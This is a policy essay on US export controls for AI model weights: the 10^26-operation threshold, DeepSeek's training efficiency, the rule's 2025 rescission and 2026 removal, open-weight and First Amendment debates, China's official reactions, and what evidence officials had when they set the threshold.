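The result weakens the case for using compute to measure capability. Meta had used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train its largest Llama 3 model, more than 11 times as many as V3 required, yet V3 was better. A rule that ranked the two models by compute would have put them in the wrong order. As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach any given level of capability, including a dangerous one. If officials set a threshold at 10^26 operations because they expect danger at that level, it may therefore come to miss equally dangerous models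 trained with less compute.

V3 is much weaker evidence about the frontier. OpenAI and Anthropic had first released GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the spring and early summer of 2024, and neither company had disclosed how much compute it used to train its model. V3 therefore showed that a Chinese developer could catch up with models several months old, but not that anyone could use a thirtieth of the compute to match a model trained with 10^26 operations. An American company with far more chips could adopt DeepSeek's published methods and presumably train something better. DeepSeek's tests of knowledge, mathematics and code did not measure whether V3 could help someone build a weapon.

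The rule's defenders could reply that scale still mattered despite gains in efficiency. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy described the rule as a bet that greater scale in computing power, data and use would probably produce major AI breakthroughs over the next decade. BIS had aimed the rule at the generation of models after the current one, which DeepSeek had matched.

That reply does not work for the provision that was supposed to relax the control as open models improved. BIS would raise the threshold only if matching the best open-weight model with published methods took more than 10^26 operations. V3 was probably the best open-weight model when BIS released the rule, and DeepSeek had just shown that about 3.3 × 10^24 operations were enough to train it. An efficient open model could therefore match closed models without raising the threshold. Suppose an American company trained a closed-weight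 model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and a Chinese company then published an equally good open-weight model trained with only 5 × 10^25. The American company would still need a license or an exception to export its weights even though anyone could download an equivalent model, which is the situation BIS had designed the moving threshold to prevent.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026). If that estimate is right, even a perfectly enforced control on closed weights would keep a new cyber capability scarce for only about half a year. Officials could use that time to prepare defenses, but the control would have given them less of it than BIS's confidence in a large gap suggested.

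### Announcement in 2025, removal in 2026

On May 9, 2025, David Sacks, the White House official responsible for AI and cryptocurrency policy, wrote that "to win the AI race, the AI diffusion rule must go" (Klimasinska, *AI Diffusion Rule Must Go, Trump Administration Says*, 2025). BIS announced the rescission four days later, two days before companies had to comply. In the announcement, Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffery Kessler instructed enforcement officials not to enforce the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). BIS also said it planned to publish a regulation formalizing the rescission and would issue a replacement in the future, but the law firm Baker McKenzie observed that it did not say when, or what the replacement would contain.

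A press release cannot repeal a regulation, so ECCN 4E091, the export control on model weights, stayed on the Commerce Control List, unenforced, for 18 months after the announcement. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed it with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on publication on November 19, 2026. During those 18 months, a company that exported covered weights without a license would have been relying on BIS's decision not to enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster noted a related uncertainty for chip exporters, who could not tell whether parts of the diffusion rule that restated older guidance still applied. BIS kept some of the diffusion rule in November, including a license exception for chip manufacturing.

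BIS justified the withdrawal in May 2025 mainly by saying that the rule would have stifled American innovation, imposed burdensome requirements on companies, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status." Companies and allies had raised the same objections, which were overwhelmingly about chips. BIS did not mention model weights in the announcement or explain why they no longer needed a control.

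Sacks added another argument in Riyadh that week. Maccioni, Saba and colleagues reported for Reuters that he said there had been "a great deal of misunderstanding" about the diversion of chips, and that spreading American technology to a friend like Saudi Arabia posed no risk at all. This was at least a factual claim, but it concerned smuggling and the reliability of an ally.

None of the stated reasons was based on new information about capabilities. Neither BIS nor Sacks cited a test result or an intelligence assessment, or claimed that frontier models had turned out to be safer than the Biden administration feared. They did not cite DeepSeek either, although it would have helped their case. Officials may have had private reasons, but a simpler explanation fits the public record: a new administration sided with the companies and governments that disliked the chip limits.

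The rule that removed ECCN 4E091 supports this reading. In it, BIS justified new chip controls by warning that hostile countries with enough computing power could train and run models that help develop weapons of mass destruction or coordinate cyber-espionage. BIS had cited much the same dangers in January 2025 to justify controlling weights, so it was evidently still worried about what models could do when it dropped the weight control.

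FDD's *Trump Administration Discards Proposed Framework for Preventing Diversion of AI Tech* (2025), a brief from a hawkish Washington think tank, conceded that the rule was too rigid for allies and partners but criticized the administration for withdrawing it without offering a clear alternative.

### Open weights and free speech

By 2026 the debate had shifted to whether any control on weights could do much good. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that because the diffusion rule exempted published models, it covered only a narrow class of models and left out most open development. An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, opposes closing that gap by controlling open-weight models too, because such controls would probably be porous and would disrupt innovation and American influence. It recommends assessing each model's risks and choosing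 a suitable way to release it. On either view, a government can do little about weights that are already public.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, takes a similar view, arguing that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but holds that export controls can still work if applied only at the right chokepoints. A license is useful while somebody can still withhold something, such as the chips needed for training or the weights of a model its developer has kept private.

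Most of the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese, so the US government often can't control whether such models are published. Lawfare reported that on June 13, 2026, the day after the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two models, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised that any company could download it and run it on its own hardware. Z.ai must have trained the model well before the order, so the release is poor evidence that Z.ai was reacting to it. But the release does show that restricting two American models does little to limit the global supply of models.

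China's policy could change this. Webster points out that Xi Jinping endorsed open-source AI in a July 2026 speech but also called for security and controllability, and that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance them. Chinese restrictions on open releases would probably do more to keep frontier weights scarce than an American license requirement.

Some Americans would rather compete than restrict exports. A letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August calls open-weight models an important part of the foundation for American leadership in AI. Hedlin wants the government to make safer open-weight models a national priority. Schiffer (2026), in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, argues that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. That argument is a problem for weight controls meant to preserve an American lead, but it matters less if the goal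 is to keep a dangerous model from terrorists for a few months while its developer and the government prepare.

The US Constitution may limit weight controls as well. If courts treat model weights as speech, requiring a license to publish them is a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it happens, which American courts rarely allow. The closest precedent comes from encryption. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that licensing the export of encryption source code violated the First Amendment, although the court later withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. Weights are harder to classify as speech than source code is, because programmers write code partly for other people to read, whereas a training algorithm produces weights that almost nobody can interpret.

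Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should have First Amendment protections either way. The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case: officials had to decide quickly, a court had to review the decision promptly, and the censor bore the burden of justifying a ban. A presumption of denial, like the one in the diffusion rule, puts the burden on the applicant instead.

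BIS largely avoided this First Amendment problem in 2025 by exempting published weights. ECCN 4E091 mostly governed private transfers of trade secrets between companies, which have little to do with public debate. A developer would have a much stronger First Amendment claim if the government ordered it to apply for a license before posting weights online for everyone.

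## The case that the controls are escalation

Many Chinese officials and commentators regard the American controls as a campaign to hold China back under the pretext of national security. China's Ministry of Commerce expressed this view on January 13, 2025, the day BIS released the diffusion rule. According to *China firmly opposes US restrictions on AI exports* (2025), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, a ministry spokesperson accused the Biden administration of misusing export controls and blatantly violating multilateral trade rules. The spokesperson also said the rule extended American jurisdiction abroad and obstructed other countries' normal trade with China.

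The Foreign Ministry was harsher the next day. According to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on January 14, 2025*, Guo accused the United States of abusing export controls "to maliciously suppress China." Guo called AI "humanity's common asset" and said Washington had chosen to "split the world into tiers" to maintain its supremacy. Guo said the real purpose was to deprive developing countries, including China, of the right to make their own scientific progress, called this a "roadblock strategy," and spoke of fears of "a new tech Cold War." In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on June 5, 2026*, Mao restated the principle, saying that AI should not be "owned by major countries."

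Both ministries pointed out that American technology companies and industry groups also opposed the rule. Guo's complaint about tiers resembled that of the European governments left out of the favored group. In these remarks, however, neither ministry answered BIS's warnings about biological weapons or about weights leaking to terrorists. Someone who thinks national security is only a pretext has no need to answer them, but the omission is a major weakness in the Chinese case for anyone who takes those dangers seriously.

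### Objections to chip controls

Most of what the ministries have said since then is about chips. On May 13, 2025, BIS announced that it would withdraw the diffusion rule, which China had condemned, and issued guidance on Huawei's Ascend AI chips. BIS warned that using the chips could violate American export controls because Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology. It also warned companies about letting American chips be used to train Chinese models. On May 16, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian demanded an end to American "unilateral bullying," according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop suppression of Chinese tech enterprises, AI industry* (2025). Zhao's *China urges US to stop tech suppression* (2025) also quotes Lin complaining of "malicious blockades."

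The Ascend guidance, which discourages the rest of the world from buying Chinese chips, is good evidence for the Chinese view. Keeping American technology from leaking is an obvious reason to restrict American chips, but discouraging purchases of Chinese ones is harder to explain unless the government also wants to hold back a competitor.

The Commerce Ministry objected again on June 4, 2026, when the United States moved to close what it called loopholes in its chip rules, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls* (2026). The ministry used its strongest language on November 17, the day after the Commerce Department announced the rule on remote access to chips. It said the rule departed from a consensus between the two countries' leaders and that "China will take countermeasures" if the United States insisted on "going its own way," according to Global Times' *China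 strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). In January 2025 the ministry had promised only the vaguer "necessary measures." The Foreign Ministry called the new restrictions "typical economic coercion," according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

The threat may be partly a bargaining position. The two presidents were due to meet within days, as Stanciuc notes in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (2026), and the Commerce Ministry also called for settling differences through consultation when it made the threat.

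### The near silence on weights

In its statement of January 13, 2025, the Commerce Ministry said that the United States was tightening controls on "AI chips and model parameters." The phrase "model parameters," meaning weights, is the only reference to the weight control in either ministry's remarks on the diffusion rule. The ministry treated the control as a further tightening of the chip controls, although the United States had never controlled weights before. When BIS removed ECCN 4E091 in November 2026, in a rule that also tightened the chip controls, neither ministry mentioned the removal in its protest.

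Chinese officials had plenty of information about the weight control. On May 19, 2025, 赛迪智库, the CCID think tank affiliated with China's industry ministry, published *人工智能扩散框架* (2025), a Chinese translation of the rule's main contents, in the hope that government departments would find it useful. The translation covers the controls on both weights and chips. Its introduction describes the rule's aims much as BIS did, as strengthening American control over advanced chips and AI models and building an ecosystem that the United States and its allies could trust. The introduction contains strikingly little of Guo's language, though it is a translator's note and not an intelligence assessment.

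A likelier explanation is that the weight control would have done China very little harm. American developers kept their best weights private for commercial reasons and were not offering copies to Chinese companies, so the presumption of denial would have blocked few if any sales.

China had a better grievance about jurisdiction, since the rule covered some models that Chinese companies had trained themselves. A Chinese company that wanted to move such a model's weights to its own data center in Malaysia would have needed an American license, with a presumption of denial. The Commerce Ministry's complaint about extraterritorial jurisdiction fits this case well, though the spokesperson did not mention such transfers and may have had only chips in mind.

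### Access to American models

In 2026, the Commerce Ministry began to object to limits on the use of American models. The diffusion rule had not restricted such use. American officials were accusing Chinese developers of large-scale distillation of American models and threatening sanctions. In July, in *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate*, the ministry called this "a typical form of AI hegemonism." After three American security agencies issued an advisory on distillation in September, the ministry replied in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) that distillation was normal practice and that American companies did it to Chinese models. It also attacked the "broad geographic restrictions" in some American companies' user agreements and suspected Washington of trying to give those terms official support.

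This is the closest the ministry came to arguing that China is entitled to use American frontier models. But it objected to private contracts and threatened sanctions, and did not ask for the weights.

The transcripts of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's first four regular briefings after the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, held on June 15, 16, 17 and 18, contain no question or comment about it. The order might have seemed an ideal target for criticism, since it applied to all foreign nationals and, according to Chow's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (2026), was the first export control aimed at specific AI models. 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin that Shenzhen's commerce development center published on June 22, lists the order under American news, but the only official Chinese protest in its table of contents is about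 something else.

The silence could have ordinary explanations. Spokespeople at these briefings mostly answer what reporters ask, and that week reporters asked mainly about Iran. Anthropic did not sell its models in China anyway. The Commerce Ministry may also have commented elsewhere, or either ministry may have commented later.

### Containment, or a gift to Chinese suppliers

Chinese academics responded to the order faster than the Foreign Ministry did. Fudan University in Shanghai published an analysis, *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), within three days. On June 26, *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared the order to Cold War tactics and saw it as a sign of Washington's "tightening grip on frontier AI technologies." The article appeared in *China Daily*, a state-run English-language newspaper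 for foreign readers, so it is better evidence of the argument China wants to make abroad than of what its strategists tell each other.

Other Chinese commentators predict that the controls will fail. Two days after BIS released the diffusion rule, China Daily reported the view that the rule would push Chinese companies to invest more in research and achieve breakthroughs in AI chips. Wang (2025), in *Ministry slams latest US trade restrictions*, cited officials and experts who expected American restrictions to heighten tensions between the two countries and strengthen China's self-reliance instead of slowing its progress.

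The controls could help China even though Beijing protests them bitterly, because they hurt Chinese companies that buy chips but help those that sell them. A Chinese developer that cannot get NVIDIA chips pays more for worse hardware or trains a smaller model, and Huawei gains a customer. The controls therefore work somewhat like a Chinese tariff on American chips, protecting Chinese manufacturers at the expense of the Chinese companies that use their products. China could suffer in the short run and have a stronger chip industry years later.

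Controls on weights are different because they took no foreign supplier out of the Chinese market. No American company was selling weights to Chinese developers, who already had every commercial reason to build their own frontier models. Chinese officials would also have reason to predict that controls will backfire whether or not they believed it, since the prediction might persuade Washington to drop the controls.

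### The security dilemma

Western scholars of international relations have a more general account of how such controls could make both countries less safe. In 1950, the political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" for a situation in which a state arms out of fear, its neighbors feel threatened and arm in turn, and all of them end up less secure although none wanted to attack. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the danger is greatest when attacking is easier than defending and when states cannot tell each other's defensive preparations from offensive ones. Herz and Jervis were not writing about AI, but Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race for AI dominance could encourage developers to neglect safety and make conflict more likely.

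Applied to export controls, the argument has three premises:

1. The control denies a rival a capability that it values.
2. The rival cannot verify that the motive is defensive.
3. The rival therefore plans for the worst, and assumes that the other side is preparing to dominate it.

On this view, the rival speeds up its own program or retaliates. This alarms the country that imposed the control, which then tightens it.

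**Is the capability worth having?** Chips are clearly worth having, since Chinese companies have gone to great trouble to buy them or rent them abroad. The case for weights is much weaker. Nobody was offering them, and China's Commerce Ministry maintained in July 2026 that some Chinese models had "already taken the lead in certain capabilities." A country that believes this loses less from being refused a copy of an American model. Defenders of the security-dilemma argument can answer that the control was written for future models, that China might one day badly want weights it could do without in 2025, and that a refusal may offend even when it does no practical harm. But BIS abandoned the control before anyone had to comply, so China never found out what it would lose.

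American officials made the defensive explanation for the controls hard for Chinese analysts to believe. Under both Biden and Trump, they said openly that they wanted the United States to lead in AI.

This supports the charge of containment but is a problem for the security dilemma argument. In Herz's version, each side wants only safety and misreads the other. If the United States does want to keep China behind, China has read it correctly, and the two countries have a conflict of interest. Better explanations from Washington would not resolve that conflict, because either the United States would have to scale back its aims or China would have to accept second place.

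A rival can also learn something about motives from the design of a control, as Jervis's distinction between offensive and defensive preparations suggests. Guard patrols around a data center and limits on how fast weights can leave it protect the model without harming China. A refusal to sell chips may keep them from a weapons program, but it also slows Chinese hospitals and software companies. Much of the weight control was protective, and its review policy did not single out China. CCID's analysts could see these provisions, but they could not tell from the text how Washington would later use its licensing power, and the chip limits in the same rule gave them grounds for suspicion.

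Direct talks might help. The Commerce Ministry said in its September statement that the two presidents had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI and that China was willing to have "constructive and professional discussions." American officials could use the dialogue to show why a particular model worried them. That would establish that the danger was real, though the United States might also want an advantage.

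The ministries' statements are poor evidence that China plans for the worst, because protest is routine and takes almost no effort. In October 2025 the Foreign Ministry accused Britain of "overstretching" national security over a planned wind turbine investment, according to Xinhua's *China warns UK against overstretching national security concept* (2025). It made the same accusation against the United States that December over drones, as Zhou reported in *China opposes US suppressing Chinese companies* (2025), and in July 2026 over humanoid robots, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. overstretching concept of national security* (2026). It even did so on June 17, 2026, when a reporter asked about news that Washington had held off on blacklisting DeepSeek and other Chinese companies to avoid raising tensions.

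A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how little a routine protest reveals. Suppose that the ministries protest against 95% of the controls that seriously alarm Chinese leaders and 90% of those that do not. An observer who starts with even odds that a given control has alarmed them, and then hears a protest, should put the probability at

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%

which is barely a change. If the ministries say nothing, the probability falls to

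0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.10) ≈ 33%

On these assumptions, silence is much more informative than protest. The ministries' near silence on weights therefore has some value as evidence, even after allowing for which questions reporters asked.

Chinese officials also did not always sound as if they expected the worst. At the January 2025 briefing where Guo accused the United States of malicious suppression, a reporter asked about President Biden's record on China. Guo replied that relations over the previous four years had "remained stable on the whole" and mentioned more than 20 channels of communication that the two governments had restored or created. A government can talk calmly while preparing for a struggle, but China had set itself the goal of leading the world in AI in a 2017 national plan, five years before the first broad American chip controls. Anyone who blames the controls for China's ambitions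 has to show that they added to a program already under way.

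## What officials knew, and whether it set the threshold

China's ministries treated the diffusion rule as an attempt to preserve American supremacy. BIS said it issued the rule because experts across the US government expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities much easier. If that expectation led to the control on model weights, officials should have learned something about frontier models before they chose 10^26 operations as the threshold, or at least before they reused the number in January 2025. They could have learned it from mandatory reports, government tests, intelligence or private conversations with developers.

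### Reports from developers

Information sharing was voluntary at first. According to Covington's *The White House Sets Forth Vision for AI Procurement and Deployment* (2025), the Biden administration persuaded more than a dozen American AI companies in 2023 to promise to share safety information and run red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm.

On October 30, 2023, President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) made reporting compulsory for companies that were developing, or planned to develop, powerful general-purpose models that could pose a serious security risk. In practice, a company had to report if a model's training took more than 10^26 operations. It had to describe the training and how it was protected, say who held the weights and how they guarded them, and hand over its red-team results. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report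 each cluster's location and computing power.

BIS collected the first answers through a mandatory survey sent on January 26, 2024. That September, it proposed quarterly reports instead in a Federal Register (2024) notice. Each quarter, a company would have told BIS about any training run above the threshold that it planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. In the notice, BIS asked for test results on whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to get biological weapons, found and exploited software vulnerabilities, or could copy itself.

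BIS had a right to the information that would justify a control on weights, but it probably received much less. It estimated in the notice that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and it said the minimum threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use." A company cannot red-team a model it has not trained, so the answers from 2024 must have dealt largely with plans, computing clusters and security, although companies may also have sent results for smaller models.

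The cluster reports may have been the more useful ones. The order covered clusters with a theoretical peak of more than 10^20 operations per second. That takes about 100,000 of the advanced chips that the White House used as its yardstick in the diffusion rule. At 40% of peak speed, such a cluster would reach the model threshold in

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 million seconds

or 29 days. Officials who knew where these clusters were had a good idea of who could soon train a model above the threshold, but not of what the model would be able to do.

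BIS based the survey on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the government study whether American industry can supply the military. Most of the notice therefore concerns whether military suppliers could get good models and whether those models were reliable and secure. BIS also wanted to know whether safeguards could stop foreign adversaries from stealing or misusing models, a concern close to the purpose of the weight control.

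The quarterly system never started. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. BIS had released the diffusion rule a week earlier.

### The AI Safety Institute's tests

The US AI Safety Institute was a small office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which, like BIS, is part of the Commerce Department. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a wiki entry, puts its first budget at $10 million. The Institute could not compel companies, but in August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements that gave it access to major new models before and after release.

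Before January 2025 the Institute published results for two models, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December. It tested both with its British counterpart, comparing each model's scores with those of several older models on the same tasks. The American team tested cyber skills with 40 public exercises in which a model has to break into a practice system or crack a code. o1 solved 45% of them, against 35% for the best comparison model. Claude did about as well as the best model it was compared with. The American team's public biology tests covered research skills such as interpreting laboratory protocols and working with DNA sequences, which are useful to graduate students as well as to weapon makers.

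The testers also tried publicly known ways to bypass Claude's safeguards, and most worked. If ordinary users could bypass a model's safeguards, using it through an app was less different from holding its weights than BIS suggested in the diffusion rule, at least for the models of 2024.

BIS might well have based its remark that existing models had shown "concerning capabilities" on these tests, but they give little support to a threshold of 10^26 operations. Neither company had disclosed how many operations it used to train its model, and the testers did not relate their scores to training compute, so the two results gave no basis for predicting what a model trained with 10^26 operations could do. Much of o1's improvement also came from reasoning at length before it answered, which a count of training operations does not include.

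The government also ran tests that it did not publish. Anthropic has said that the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, began assessing Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in April 2024. Officials there know things about weapons design that companies are not allowed to know, so they could judge a model's answers better than Anthropic could. They would also have had good reason to keep the results secret.

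### An inherited number

| Date | What officials did or received |
|---|---|
| October 30, 2023 | Executive Order 14110 sets 10^26 operations as the trigger for reports |
| January 26, 2024 | BIS sends developers its mandatory survey |
| February and April 2024 | Two public assessments warn of weapons and cyber risks |
| August 2024 | The AI Safety Institute signs its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI |
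| September 11, 2024 | BIS proposes quarterly reports and keeps the 10^26 trigger |
| November and December 2024 | The Institute publishes its first two test reports |
| January 13, 2025 | BIS releases the diffusion rule, again with 10^26 |

The number 10^26 cannot have come from the survey or the Institute's tests, because it was already in the executive order, which preceded both. The order required the Commerce Department to work out technical conditions for reporting and used 10^26 as a stopgap until the department had done so. It did not present the number as a finding about danger.

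BIS therefore had an instruction to reconsider the number and, from early 2024, private information to help it do so. The September 2024 notice raised one of the order's other figures, the networking speed that defines a large cluster, from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It left 10^26 unchanged, and four months later BIS used that number in ECCN 4E091. Officials may have checked it against the survey answers and found that it still suited them. But if they had discovered a particular danger at a particular level of compute, it would be quite a coincidence for that level to match a provisional figure from 2023. A match would be less surprising than it seems, though, because regulators like round powers of ten and only two or three were plausible.

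ECCN 4E091, the entry controlling model weights, had no separate threshold for biological models, which is harder to reconcile with a threshold based on danger. BIS's most detailed example of the threat was such a model. The executive order had set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold, presumably because a specialized model can be dangerous at a much smaller size. A developer that trained a closed-weight model on gene sequences with 10^24 operations would have had to report it under the order, but could have exported the weights without a license under the new entry. BIS may have thought a lower threshold pointless because academic groups publish the weights of many biological models and the control exempted published weights, but it did not say so in the preamble.

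Officials could have learned something alarming before October 2023. In July of that year, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a Senate subcommittee about a six-month study the company had conducted with biosecurity experts. He said that models could already supply some of the harder steps in making a biological weapon, and that on current trends they might supply all of them within two or three years. Anthropic had also briefed government officials, who, according to Amodei, found the results disquieting.

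Amodei's forecast is the best public evidence that capability information reached the government in time to affect the order. It may help explain why the order required reports about biological weapons. It explains much less about the threshold, which is a number of operations, because the forecast was in years. Officials could have converted years into operations by estimating how fast training runs were growing, but the result would have been very uncertain, and nobody has published such an estimate as the basis for 10^26.

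A simpler explanation is that the threshold was a little higher than the training compute of any model that existed at the time. Outside researchers put the training compute of GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. By January 2025 the gap had narrowed. The law firm Perkins Coie estimated in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) that 10^26 was roughly double the compute of the most advanced models, and concluded that the control would not affect any existing one. Such a threshold lets officials regulate the next generation of models without disrupting current business. To set it, they need to know how large training runs are, and they could largely learn that from published estimates.

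### The evidence BIS cited

In the preamble to the diffusion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited two public documents on the dangers of AI: the intelligence community's annual threat assessment of February 5, 2024, and a Homeland Security report of April 26, 2024, on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. As BIS summarizes them, both describe possibilities, namely that AI models "have the potential" to help non-experts develop weapons and that advances "may lower" the barriers. Both predate the Institute's agreements with developers, so they cannot reflect its tests. They are reasonable grounds for worrying about AI, but in BIS's summary neither gives a reason to set the threshold at 10^26 operations rather than 10^25.

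BIS relied on a prediction by unnamed government experts to set the threshold. It also said it had spent about a year with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and the intelligence agencies studying what would happen if the most advanced models, or the means to make them, spread around the world. They asked technical experts how best to control that spread.

So many agencies could hardly have spent a year on the subject without seeing some nonpublic information. The preamble doesn't describe it, and the public file adds little. According to the Federal Register (2025), the rule's docket had 67 comments but no supporting documents. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) lists no test report, but it does refer readers to a speech by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the first meeting of an international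 network of AI safety institutes, so officials evidently thought of safety testing and export control as related projects.

Nonpublic information is easier to detect in the chip limits. BIS set quarterly allocations of computing power for vetted data-center operators through 2027, and said it had derived them from "an extensive analysis" of the clusters needed to train the largest models and how fast those clusters would grow. The allocation for the first quarter of 2026 was 1,899 million TPP, or about 120,000 chips by the White House's measure. BIS meant the allocations to trail the frontier by about 12 months, so it seems to have believed that a leading developer needed about 120,000 chips in early 2025. By the same reasoning, it expected that number to reach about 320,000 around the start of 2026 or soon after.

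Companies had been reporting their clusters to BIS since early 2024, and BIS almost certainly considered those reports when it made this forecast. It could also have made the forecast without them, because in 2024 the developer xAI announced a cluster of 100,000 chips in Memphis, Tennessee, and other companies were publicizing their plans. If confidential reporting shaped any part of the diffusion rule, it was probably the allocations rather than the weight threshold, since the allocations changed from quarter to quarter and depended on facts that companies had to disclose.

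The survey also covered who held models' weights and how companies protected them. BIS had refused to set the threshold lower because the weights of smaller models were already stored around the world. So confidential reports may have influenced the weight control after all, by showing officials which models it was too late to control.

### Tests that could only loosen the control

BIS did plan to use capability tests once the control was in effect, through technical opinions that the AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department could issue on whether a closed-weight model was exempt. But these opinions could only release a model from control. If the Institute had tested a closed-weight model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations and found that it gave a novice serious help with a biological weapon, ECCN 4E091 still would not have applied, and BIS would have had to amend the regulation or use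 some other power. The exemption depended on "widely used benchmarks," which mostly test general ability in subjects like mathematics and programming rather than danger.

The Institute's methods for judging dangerous capabilities were also unfinished. In January 2025 NIST was still asking for comments on the second draft of its guidance on managing the risk that people misuse such models. Officials who doubted that anyone could yet measure danger reliably had a sound reason to base the threshold on the number of operations used in training. If that was their reason, BIS used compute because it lacked good enough information about capabilities.

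### What the officials said

Four senior officials explained the rule in the press release that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the same day. Raimondo said that managing the risks required taking account of "the evolution of AI technology, the capabilities of our adversaries," and what allies wanted. Under Secretary Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, predicted that AI would "only grow more powerful" and that highly capable models with military and civilian uses would emerge. Matthew Borman, the acting head of export administration, spoke of AI's potential use in weapons systems. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan stressed American leadership and the evasion of earlier controls. All four talked about where the technology was heading, and none mentioned a test or a model that had done something alarming.

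Sullivan was more candid a few days later in an interview with the journalists Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen. He pointed out that earlier transformative technologies, such as nuclear weapons and the internet, had been developed in or near the government, whereas private companies were developing AI. Ben Buchanan, formerly President Biden's special adviser on AI, made a similar point to the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein in March 2025. Buchanan thought extraordinarily capable systems might well arrive during President Trump's second term, and he defended export controls as a way to stay ahead of China.

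Neither man explained in these interviews why the threshold was 10^26 or cited a test as the basis for it. Their remarks suggest that the White House was acting on a forecast that many people in the industry shared. Officials can form such a forecast from public trends, and access to private results might only have made them more confident. Both men also had a policy to defend, so they had reason to hint at any secret finding that strongly supported it, though officials with security clearances learn to avoid such hints.

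### Briefings that leave no record

Someone who believes that secret knowledge drove the control can reply that they would expect to see the same evidence. The most alarming results would be classified. A company might secretly show a dangerous output to a few officials, who would later describe themselves in a preamble as "technical experts." The Defense Production Act also forbids the government to publish what companies told BIS in the survey, unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defense.

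Officials would have kept secret information about model capabilities quiet, so their silence is only weak evidence that they had none. The possibility of secret information is less persuasive as an explanation for the threshold. A secret briefing could explain why officials feared the next generation of models, but BIS's decisions to keep a stopgap threshold and drop the biological one are public, and a briefing about biological weapons should have led BIS to keep the biological threshold.

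Several kinds of record would settle the matter:

- Drafts of Executive Order 14110 from the summer of 2023, with any memo that compares 10^26 with other thresholds.
- The answers to BIS's 2024 survey, especially any red-team results.
- Papers from the year-long review, including the unnamed experts' assessment of models at 10^26 operations.
- Successive drafts of ECCN 4E091, which would show whether the threshold ever moved and what had happened just before it did.

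If officials drafted a different number, then received a test result, and then chose the final figure, that would be strong evidence that capability information set the threshold. The evidence would point strongly the other way if they justified 10^26 in a memo only by noting that it was familiar to industry and above every existing model. Historians may have to wait for such records, because the public can't request them from the Biden White House until January 2030, five years after the administration ended, and the government can withhold some categories for up to 12 years and classified material for longer.

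### Reporting channels in late 2026

The government now relies on voluntary access. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register (2026) on June 5, directs officials to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models." Unlike the 2023 order, this one starts from what a model can do, but the benchmarking process covers only cyber capabilities and not biological weapons.

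The White House considered asking developers to share covered models up to 90 days before release, but the final executive order reduced this to up to 30 days. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) reports that the White House withdrew the earlier draft on May 21 after the president reportedly worried that it would hold American companies back against Chinese ones. Google and Microsoft had already agreed in May to give the government access to their models for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. The AI Safety Institute continues under the name CAISI.

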